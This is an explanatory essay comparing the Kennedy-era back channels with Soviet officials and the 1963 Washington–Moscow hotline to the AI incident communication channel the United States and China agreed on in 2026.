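# Cold War back-channel diplomacy as a model for US–China AI communication

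## What was the Bolshakov channel, and did it work?

A back channel is a confidential line between leaders that runs through trusted intermediaries and bypasses the normal diplomatic service. US President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used two in the early 1960s. In 1961 and 1962 the President's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met regularly with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working undercover as a journalist in Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy turned instead to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite Cold War crisis communication as a precedent for relations between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or threatens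 serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of control.

A hotline, unlike a back channel, is a permanent link that governments officially agree on and keep for emergencies, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks are between private experts only. Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov both worked for their governments, so their meetings were not Track II, although private journalists carried some of the messages.

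### What was at stake in Berlin and Cuba

The four victors of the Second World War divided Berlin, which left the western sectors more than 100 miles inside communist East Germany. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) traces the Berlin crisis to November 1958, when Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their forces and warned that East Germany would otherwise take control of the access routes to West Berlin. He let that deadline lapse and issued a second ultimatum at his summit with Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. American planners seriously discussed using nuclear weapons to keep the routes open, and in July Kennedy spoke on television about fallout shelters. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August.

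Khrushchev secretly sent Soviet nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, then run a covert campaign of sabotage and assassination plots against Fidel Castro. The historian Sheldon Stern, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, finds ample evidence, some of it from Soviet archives, that Khrushchev meant the missiles to deter a second invasion. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. A day later he publicly demanded that it also remove its nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy afterwards put the odds of nuclear war at one in three, according to Blanton in *Annals of Blinksmanship*, a review of new histories of the crisis from the late 1990s.

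### How a message travelled

Bolshakov was publicly a magazine editor but worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The *List of Names* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian identifies him as editor in chief of *USSR* and, from October 1962, as counselor at the Soviet embassy. His friend Frank Holeman, a reporter for the New York *Daily News*, had some experience as a go-between. In 1958, *Time* reports, Holeman and a GRU officer relayed messages about Berlin between Vice President Richard Nixon and Khrushchev.

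The first meeting took place on 9 May 1961, three weeks after the Bay of Pigs. According to Kempe's *Berlin 1961* (2011), Robert Kennedy's press officer arranged it through Holeman, who brought Bolshakov to the Justice Department by taxi. Kennedy and Bolshakov sat on a park bench nearby. Bolshakov later recalled Kennedy saying that people around Khrushchev would welcome "truthful firsthand information" and would find a way to pass it on. Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), which excerpts an op-ed by the journalist Evan Thomas, takes this quotation from a biography of the President, which took it from Bolshakov's memory. Slate's *JFK's Russian Conspiracy* (2017) dates the first meeting to late May instead.

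From then on the channel worked mostly by word of mouth. Robert Kennedy met Bolshakov, often in his own office, and explained the President's views. Bolshakov wrote up the conversation and cabled it to Moscow. After the first meeting, which lasted five hours, he stayed up all night writing his report. Moscow then decided what Bolshakov could discuss and how he should raise it. He brought the reply to Robert Kennedy, who took no notes and reported to his brother only in conversation. Kempe had to piece the exchanges together from Soviet records, participants' recollections and an oral history that he found unsatisfying.

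In September 1961 Khrushchev began a private correspondence with Kennedy, which State Department files call the "Pen Pal" letters. According to a memoir by Robert Kennedy's son, quoted by Gateway to Russia, Bolshakov delivered a long letter to the President's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, folded inside a copy of the *New York Times*. Khrushchev wanted to write without regard to the press, and told Kennedy that if he disagreed, he could "consider that this letter did not exist". Kennedy replied on 16 October that the correspondence must stay "wholly private". The State Department has since published the letters in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI*, but historians have no such record of Robert Kennedy's conversations with Bolshakov.

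Very few Americans knew about the meetings. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, learned their extent only three decades later, Slate reports, and the CIA knew nothing. The secrecy let the President try out positions that opponents in Washington would have attacked. For example, his government publicly demanded 20 on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, but Robert Kennedy indicated through Bolshakov that 10 might do if the Soviets proposed it themselves. The secrecy also meant that no Soviet specialist in the American government could check Bolshakov's statements against other information.

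### Preparing for Vienna

Before the Vienna summit, Robert Kennedy's talks with Bolshakov ran alongside ordinary diplomacy, and most of the people involved in that diplomacy did not know about the talks. President Kennedy had proposed the meeting through the State Department, and the ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, encouraged him to go ahead after the Bay of Pigs. The embassies in Moscow and Bonn sent briefing cables, and the National Security Archive (2018) notes that Bonn wanted Kennedy to be tough with Khrushchev.

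Kempe thinks the Soviets gained much more from the exchange than the Americans did. They learned from the first meeting that the President wanted a summit, feared that Khrushchev thought him weak, disliked the idea of negotiating over Berlin's status, and cared most about a test ban. Robert Kennedy gained no new insight into Khrushchev and left with the false impression that Khrushchev accepted the President's conditions for the summit. Kempe attributes the imbalance to the two men's positions. Robert Kennedy knew his brother's mind and was free to bargain, while Bolshakov only carried messages and knew little of what Khrushchev really thought.

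The summit gives some support to a more favorable view of the channel. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a neutral Laos, where a Soviet-backed insurgency was threatening the government, and Slate points out that Kennedy had already proposed this through the back channel. The meeting went badly on Berlin and ended in the second ultimatum. Knowing the other side's position early was useful on Laos, where a deal was within reach, but did little for Berlin, where Khrushchev knew what Kennedy wanted to avoid and pressed him on it anyway.

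### Checkpoint Charlie

In October 1961, a dispute over American officials' right to enter East Berlin brought tanks to Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the new Berlin Wall. By 27 October, American and Soviet tanks stood about 100 yards apart. Prologue Magazine, the journal of the US National Archives, reports ten Soviet tanks, while Slate reports thirty. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet government had misread the American deployment as preparation to break through the wall.

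Nobody disputes that the Soviet tanks pulled back first. The American tanks followed 20 to 30 minutes later, as the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff recalled in an interview for the National Security Archive. American officials at the time thought they had forced the Soviets to back down. Garthoff learned only years later that Kennedy had sent Khrushchev a private message during the standoff.

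The reason for the withdrawal is much less certain, because the case for the back channel rests on what participants said afterwards. In an account published by the Atlantic Council, Kempe writes that Kennedy sent his brother to Bolshakov and that the Soviet tanks began to leave the next morning. In a 1964 oral history interview, Robert Kennedy credited Bolshakov with having "delivered effectively when it was a matter of importance", but he kept no record of what they said. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he ordered the withdrawal on his own initiative, confident that the Americans would follow. The President was also working through his ambassador in Moscow, so if a private message did move Khrushchev, it may not have been the one Bolshakov carried. A deal is plausible, since a private assurance could have corrected the Soviet misreading of the American tanks. Slate, which admires the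 channel, says only that it "may have been the reason" the Soviet tanks left.

### Did private messages matter more than public ones?

A single episode like this one cannot show whether private communication generally has influence in a crisis. In a study in the *American Political Science Review*, Katagiri and Min tested the question on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. Many bargaining theorists expect public threats to be more believable than private ones, because a leader who backs down in public suffers politically. Katagiri and Min suspected that public statements also contain more noise, because a government is addressing allies, rivals and its own citizens at once.

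In the April 2018 version of the paper, Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department documents for private statements, mostly cables reporting conversations with Soviet officials. For public statements they used 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, and for American perceptions 3,726 White House papers. They split the texts into 300-word segments and coded about 1,900 by hand for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force over Berlin. A statistical model trained on the hand-coded segments then scored the rest. They also used *New York Times* reports to list 91 hostile actions. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys. Finally, they compared, week by week, how many White House papers expressed concern about Soviet resolve after each kind of signal.

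Actions had the largest effect. In the models limited to statements by senior Soviet officials, each additional hostile action raised the number of White House papers expressing worry by roughly 12 to 15 percent over the long run, and each additional private threat raised it by about 5 to 8 percent. The effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. Private statements were also more consistent with one another than public ones.

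This is good evidence that officials pay attention to what an adversary tells them in private, but only indirect evidence about Bolshakov. In the study, "private" means confidential diplomatic traffic through the State Department, which the Kennedys were bypassing. Katagiri and Min also measured whether threats registered in Washington, not whether reassurances were true or whether a message ended a standoff. And they had too few weeks of data from the most intense months, June to November 1961, to estimate these effects separately.

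### How the channel failed in 1962

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev met Bolshakov and gave him an oral message for the President. According to Thomas's op-ed, as reprinted by the Jewish World Review, Bolshakov returned to Washington and on 5 October told Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union was putting only defensive weapons in Cuba. Less than two weeks later American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles there.

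It is uncertain whether Bolshakov knew he was passing on a lie. Thomas writes that he "sometimes lied" to Robert Kennedy, but the episode establishes only that the assurance was false. The editors of Dobrynin's 1962 *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* are more careful, writing that the Kennedys concluded Moscow had used Bolshakov to mislead them. Kempe describes a messenger who knew little of Khrushchev's thinking, which makes it more likely that Bolshakov was unaware of the lie but does not prove it. Bolshakov published his recollections in the Soviet magazine *Novoye Vremya* in 1989, but they could not settle the question alone, because a former intelligence officer had good reason to present himself as deceived.

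Moscow also gave the false assurance through channels other than Bolshakov. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, Kennedy complained of explicit assurances given "both publicly and privately". After the crisis he repeated the complaint to Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, in a conversation whose Soviet record the National Security Archive has published. Moscow would have deceived Washington even without a back channel. But the Kennedys had treated Bolshakov as an unusually candid source, and the deception destroyed his value to them.

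They still made some use of him. On 23 October, the day after the President announced the blockade, Holeman and another journalist, Charles Bartlett, each met Bolshakov at Robert Kennedy's request. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that "R. Kennedy and his circle" would consider trading the Jupiter missiles for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Thomas presents this as the first hint of a way out of the crisis, but "The Dangers of Back Channels", a 2017 essay in The American Interest, argues that it was a dangerous mistake.

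The essay's case starts with a secret White House recording from that evening, in which Robert Kennedy told his brother about the contacts with Bolshakov but said nothing about a missile trade. The day before, the President had told his secretary of state that he would negotiate over the Jupiters only after the Soviets agreed to withdraw from Cuba. The essay concludes that the President had probably not authorised the offer. Bolshakov's report then helped persuade Khrushchev to demand the trade publicly on 27 October, just as a simpler settlement seemed close, and the demand helped make that day one of the most dangerous of the Cold War.

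The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Robert Kennedy's silence on the recording is hard to explain if he was carrying out an instruction, although the essay allows that he may have described a two-stage plan that the journalists garbled or Bolshakov misunderstood. The effect on Khrushchev is harder to establish, because Walter Lippmann proposed the same trade in his newspaper column that week and Khrushchev could have taken the idea from there. Either way, the President did not know what offer Khrushchev attributed to him, and his advisers could not find out because there were no American notes of the conversations.

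The channel ended publicly when the *Washington Post* ran a column on 5 November by Joseph Alsop, a friend of the Kennedys, describing how Moscow had used an unnamed go-between to deceive the President. Dobrynin told Moscow the same day that the details could only have come from Robert Kennedy. He added that Kennedy had met Bolshakov once after Bolshakov returned from the Soviet Union, and had promised him a meeting with the President but never arranged it.

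### Why historians still disagree

The favourable reading draws on *"One Hell of a Gamble"* by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who gained access to Soviet files in the 1990s. Bolshakov's reports, as they summarise them, describe a warm relationship with Robert Kennedy and some 51 meetings; Slate says there were at least 35. On this view, the talks let President Kennedy show Khrushchev that he was less hawkish than his speeches. Slate argues that they made an accidental war less likely, though they may not have brought an arms-control agreement closer. Kempe accepts that the meetings were frequent but thinks they mainly exposed the administration to manipulation. The American Interest essay finds "more warnings than encouragement" in the back-channel record of the missile crisis.

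Other scholars have had little chance to check the Soviet evidence. When Blanton reviewed Fursenko and Naftali's book, very few of the documents it cites from the KGB, the Politburo and the GRU (military intelligence) were open to anyone else, and the two had not explained the terms of their access. Some of their notes give only the Russian word for "summary" and the name of the GRU. Dobrynin's telegrams to the Foreign Ministry are available in translation, but Bolshakov reported to the GRU, whose files are the most likely place to find what Moscow told him before he met Robert Kennedy on 5 October.

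## How did Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin help end the Cuban missile crisis?

After Bolshakov was discredited, Robert Kennedy took his brother's private messages to Dobrynin, who had become Soviet ambassador earlier that year. They met on 23, 27 and 28 October 1962, and at the second meeting Kennedy secretly offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Dobrynin was an accredited diplomat, but the meetings bypassed the State Department, where only a few senior officials knew of the offer. Historians can compare Dobrynin's telegrams about the meetings with Kennedy's own accounts.

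### An angry first meeting

On the evening of 23 October Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain. Dobrynin's cable about the visit appeared in English in 1995, in the same journal issue as Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*. Kennedy told him that the President had staked his political fate on Soviet assurances about Cuba and now felt deliberately deceived. Dobrynin asked why the President had not used their confidential channels before acting. Kennedy answered that there would have been no point, since even the ambassador seemed not to know about the long-range missiles. The historian Mark White confirms that Khrushchev had not told Dobrynin about them. At the door Kennedy asked what orders the Soviet captains bound for Cuba had. Dobrynin said that, as far as he knew, they were to ignore any unlawful demand to stop. Kennedy replied that the Americans intended to stop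 the ships, and left.

Kennedy told Dobrynin that he had come on his own initiative, but White writes that his brother, the President, sent him. Kennedy wrote the President a memorandum about the conversation the next day. Claiming to act alone would have let the President disown anything Kennedy said.

The meeting settled nothing, but Dobrynin suggested to Moscow that he could pass Khrushchev's private thoughts to the President through Robert Kennedy. Hershberg, in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks Dobrynin was promoting his own role in the negotiations. Dobrynin did not yet see Kennedy as a moderate. On 25 October he listed Kennedy among the officials most eager to attack Cuba. Hershberg considers this a misreading, but White's evidence makes it look less mistaken, because that afternoon Kennedy told the President's advisers that it might be better to destroy a missile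 base than to risk a clash at sea.

### The offer of 27 October

On Saturday 27 October, the President had to answer two offers from Khrushchev, a private one from the day before and a new public one that also demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles. That day a Soviet air defense battery shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a massive air strike within two days, according to *Unsung Mediator*, a study of the United Nations' role in the crisis.

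The President sent a formal letter that accepted the terms of the private offer and did not mention Turkey. He then met eight advisers and, at Secretary of State Dean Rusk's suggestion, told his brother to add orally that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too. McGeorge Bundy recalled, in an account collected by the National Security Archive, that the nine men agreed to tell nobody else. The President clearly approved this offer, though he may not have approved the hint about Turkey that had reached Bolshakov four days earlier.

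Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at his Justice Department office at 7:45 p.m. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy said that the military wanted permission to fire back if anyone shot at more American planes, which could start a chain reaction. He said the United States was prepared to bomb the missile bases if necessary, but that this might kill Soviet personnel, Moscow would surely retaliate somewhere in Europe, and a real war would follow. He also said the United States would lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union stopped work on the bases and made the weapons unusable under international control.

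Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the President saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said withdrawing them would take four to five months because of NATO procedures, and the President could say nothing about it publicly. NATO had formally approved the deployment, and Kennedy said that announcing a unilateral withdrawal would tear the alliance apart. He claimed that only two or three people in Washington besides him and his brother knew of the offer, but in fact more did. He asked for an answer the next day and gave Dobrynin a direct White House telephone number.

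The concession gave up little of military value. Bernstein (1980) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey had only fifteen Jupiters, which took hours to fire and had skins so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable them. They were more likely to attract a Soviet attack than to deter one. But the Turkish government valued them as a sign of its standing in NATO and had publicly rejected Khrushchev's trade that same day.

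### A deal, a promise or an ultimatum?

Both men left written accounts of the conversation, and Kennedy's exists in two versions.

| Account | Jupiter missiles | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, 27 October 1962 | The President is ready to agree; removal needs four to five months; nothing can be public | An answer by Sunday if possible, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" |
| Robert Kennedy's memorandum to Rusk, 30 October 1962 | No deal of any kind; a sentence mentioning four or five months is crossed out | A commitment by the next day, or the United States would remove the bases itself |
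| Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, 1969 | No deal, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis | The same demand, described as a statement of fact and not an ultimatum |

The two American versions are less reliable on Turkey. Kennedy himself appears to have crossed out a sentence in the memorandum. Hershberg published the memorandum with that sentence included, and calls the altered version a "blatant falsification of the historical record". Theodore Sorensen, the President's former speechwriter, edited *Thirteen Days*, which came out after Robert Kennedy's assassination. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen admitted that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal". He had cut the passage because the trade was still secret.

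Bernstein wrote before this admission and before Dobrynin's cable was available. He concluded that Kennedy had delivered a "hedged promise" and a "virtual ultimatum". The promise seemed hedged because it depended on NATO's later consent and Khrushchev could not show it to anyone. Bernstein knew the memorandum only through a biography of Robert Kennedy, and his quotation lacks the words about four or five months. That timeframe makes the promise considerably firmer than the version he saw.

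Both governments' later actions also suggest there was a deal. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter in which Khrushchev set out the understanding on Turkey. Kennedy returned it on 30 October, the same date as his memorandum denying any deal. He repeated that the oral agreement and its timetable stood, but said that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". On 1 November the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, forbade his negotiators at the United Nations to mention Turkey, because Washington and Moscow were handling it directly. The United States took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey on 24 April 1963, about a month later than Kennedy had indicated. It was a deal in substance, although Moscow had no document to enforce it and any public mention by the Soviets would have cancelled it.

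Whether Kennedy also gave an ultimatum depends partly on wording. In all three accounts, he denied giving one but said that the United States was prepared to remove the bases by force. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, in a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, call the demand a de facto ultimatum that Kennedy and Dobrynin agreed to treat as a request, which made it easier for Moscow to accept. They also note that Kennedy weakened his threat by predicting Soviet retaliation in Europe. They think he was asking for help in avoiding a war, because a negotiator who only wanted to frighten Khrushchev would have played down that risk.

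Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that Robert Kennedy had feared a military coup against the President. Bernstein suspected that either Khrushchev or Dobrynin had misunderstood or embroidered what Kennedy said. In Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy says only that some generals were "itching for a fight", so the coup story more likely came from Khrushchev.

### What Khrushchev had already decided

The conversation took place in the small hours of 28 October, Moscow time. Surviving notes from meetings of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling body, suggest that Khrushchev had been looking for a way out of the crisis for several days. On 25 October he ordered ships carrying longer-range missiles to turn back, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962). Two days later he increased his demands, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962)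 identifies him as the source of the demand about Turkey.

The most important evidence on the Kennedy–Dobrynin channel is the notes for 28 October, published in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Protocol No. 63* (1962). They record the words "We agree to dismantle the missile installations" and Khrushchev dictating his letter to the President before they mention Dobrynin's report, which appears only in the continuation of the session. *Unsung Mediator* gives the same order of events. Khrushchev told his colleagues "we must retreat" before the report arrived, and the report then reinforced his decision.

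Robert Kennedy's offer therefore did not persuade Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles. It probably made him hurry, since Kennedy wanted an answer that day, and it gave him a concession he had been ready to do without. Later on 28 October, Dobrynin told Kennedy that his message had found "understanding in Moscow" and that the reply would be favorable. Kennedy called this "a great relief." He asked again for strict secrecy about Turkey and said he would stay in direct contact with Dobrynin on important questions.

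Military pressure is a more likely cause of the retreat, because Khrushchev's terms followed his estimate of the danger quite closely. On 26 October he learned that American forces had gone to an alert level one step short of war and that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He dictated his conciliatory private letter the same day. On the 27th he came to believe that he could get more, and added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He settled after the U-2 was shot down and Castro warned him that an invasion was almost inevitable.

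But even a frightened leader needs terms he can accept, and those came mostly through public diplomacy. On 24 October, U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, suggested in the Security Council that a guarantee for Cuba could be exchanged for the missiles. He pressed the idea on American officials two days later. Khrushchev also accepted Thant's proposal for avoiding a confrontation at the blockade line. *Unsung Mediator* makes a good case that Thant gained time and proposed the formula the two leaders adopted in their letters. The idea may not have been his own, since some historians suspect a Soviet official gave it to him.

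The President had also prepared in case the private offer failed. Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University, to hold a statement proposing an open trade of the missiles in Cuba and Turkey. If Khrushchev refused the secret version, the President could signal Cordier to give the statement to Thant, who could present it as his own. Nobody knows whether the President would have done so. At a meeting later that Saturday evening, Robert Kennedy said the plan was to wait one more day before deciding on the Turkish trade.

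### The offer that Moscow never made

Washington was also relying on another private contact, which it had misunderstood. On 26 October John Scali, an ABC television correspondent, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle the bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Rusk thought this was the first concrete Soviet offer of the crisis. That evening he sent Scali back to say that the "highest authority" saw real possibilities in it.

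Fursenko and Naftali found a different account in KGB files, which they could read under a publisher's agreement with the Russian intelligence service. In his cable to Moscow, Feklisov explained who Scali was, which he would not have needed to do if the Kremlin had chosen Scali as a channel. He also reported that Scali had suggested the settlement. The cable reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October but stayed in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent his second letter.

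It may never be clear which of the two men proposed the terms, since each attributed them to the other. Feklisov later denied that they had discussed a settlement at lunch, but his own cable contradicts this. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men probably picked up an idea already circulating at the UN. The President nevertheless believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, and his advisers used the supposed offer to interpret Khrushchev's private letter, which was much vaguer. They were lucky that Khrushchev was willing to accept similar terms, because his government had never made the offer.

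### The price of secrecy

The President began hiding the trade within hours. He told his predecessor Dwight Eisenhower that he could not get into a deal over Turkey, and told Harry Truman that he had rejected one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured Congress that there had been "absolutely no deal".

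The deception harmed Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. On 17 October he had urged the President to treat missile bases anywhere as negotiable. Three days later he proposed a settlement that included giving up the American base at Guantánamo Bay and later holding talks on the missiles in Turkey and Italy. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, two journalists close to the President. An unnamed official told them that "Adlai wanted a Munich", comparing him to the appeasers of Hitler.

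The President wrote to Stevenson to say how much he regretted the fuss, but he had reportedly seen the passage before publication. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) cites an interview in which Bartlett described showing it to him. The historian Gregg Herken goes further and identifies the President as the unnamed official, who wrote the Munich line onto a draft. Herken relies on Alsop's letters and interviews with Alsop's family, because the annotated page no longer exists.

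Kornbluh argues that the cover-up taught a generation of scholars and policymakers that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, and that this arguably encouraged later governments to prefer force to negotiation. The first claim is well founded for the general public, though some specialists doubted this account. Kornbluh names Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) as an influential book built on the false version, while Bernstein cites the same book for the view that there had been a private bargain. The effect on later wars is much harder to show, since presidents had many other reasons for fighting them.

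Secrecy may also have mattered less to NATO than Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin. Bernstein found that American analysts expected Norway and Denmark to welcome a trade, that the Belgian ambassador to NATO had privately proposed one, and that Greek officials thought it acceptable. The Dutch and the Turks were opposed, and the British prime minister later wrote that he would have been too. But at home, an open trade would have exposed the President to accusations of weakness days before the November 1962 congressional elections.

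### From private messages to a hotline

Messages between the two capitals were dangerously slow. Dobrynin's embassy sent its coded telegrams through a commercial telegraph company. His instructions for the meeting of 28 October reached him an hour and a half after Radio Moscow had broadcast the substance of Khrushchev's reply. Khrushchev used the radio because it was faster, so Castro heard about the settlement before he received Khrushchev's letter.

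The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It carried only text, although popular accounts often depict a red telephone. Teleprinters in the Pentagon and in Moscow exchanged encrypted messages over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Written messages reduced the risk of mishearing and gave leaders time to consult their advisers before answering. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

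The hotline solved the problem of delay, but it could not have replaced Robert Kennedy's meetings with Dobrynin. Every message on it was official and left a written record, so nobody could mistake one for a journalist's private idea, as Washington had done with Scali's message. That also made the line unsuitable for the Jupiter offer, which Kennedy refused to put on paper even in a confidential letter between the two leaders.

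The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Lyndon Johnson, and they exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why they were flying, so that Soviet forces nearby would not take them for an intervention in the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance into Syria. Johnson ordered the American fleet in the Mediterranean closer to the Syrian coast and replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. A ceasefire took effect that day.

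## How do the United States and China talk about AI, and who cites the Cold War?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel, which journalists compared to the Cold War hotline. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. The agreement followed three years of official talks, with long interruptions, and a longer series of unofficial talks.

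### Official talks, 2023–26

President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. The channel led to a single meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), the officials agreed to discuss areas of concern and share their domestic approaches to AI risk, especially the safety of advanced systems. But the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

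The two governments wanted different things from the talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that they saw the talks as a specialized way to manage AI risks. China was more interested in steadying the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame the failure on the make-up of the delegations, and want each side to send both senior officials and real technical experts. Better delegations would have helped with technical questions, but not with the dispute over American restrictions.

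Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, views the Geneva talks more favorably, arguing that they made AI a standing item in official dialogue. But officials did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years.

The main agreement on AI in the Biden years came from Biden and Xi themselves, who affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, with no means of checking that either side kept to it.

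President Donald Trump and Xi revived the official talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July the two governments were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls the meeting the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

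### The Washington agreement

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, despite its headline, and gives AI one sentence. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent and He were also negotiating over tariffs. Having the same officials handle AI and trade gave AI regular senior attention but made the AI talks more vulnerable to a trade dispute.

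Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the United States reach an eight-point consensus", 2026). Berkowitz quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet.

| Subject | White House | Chinese text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" or "SI" | "artificial intelligence" |
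| Purpose of the dialogue | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Line for incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese list keeps the ordinary Chinese word for AI. The two texts probably cover the same ground, because the Trump administration seems to use SI as a new name for AI. But specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a strict reader could take the American text to exclude accidents with today's models. Both texts also refer to a "next" session, which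 suggests that the two governments count the New York talks as the first.

The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describes such mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

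Trump and Xi described their aims for AI differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control".

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The dialogue would also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

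Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for SI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls open.

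Bessent described a more specific result on 20 November. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". But he then spoke only of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the later ones might allow it if a person had ordered the operation. All three cover more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but they come from a television interview, and neither government seems to have published an agreed text.

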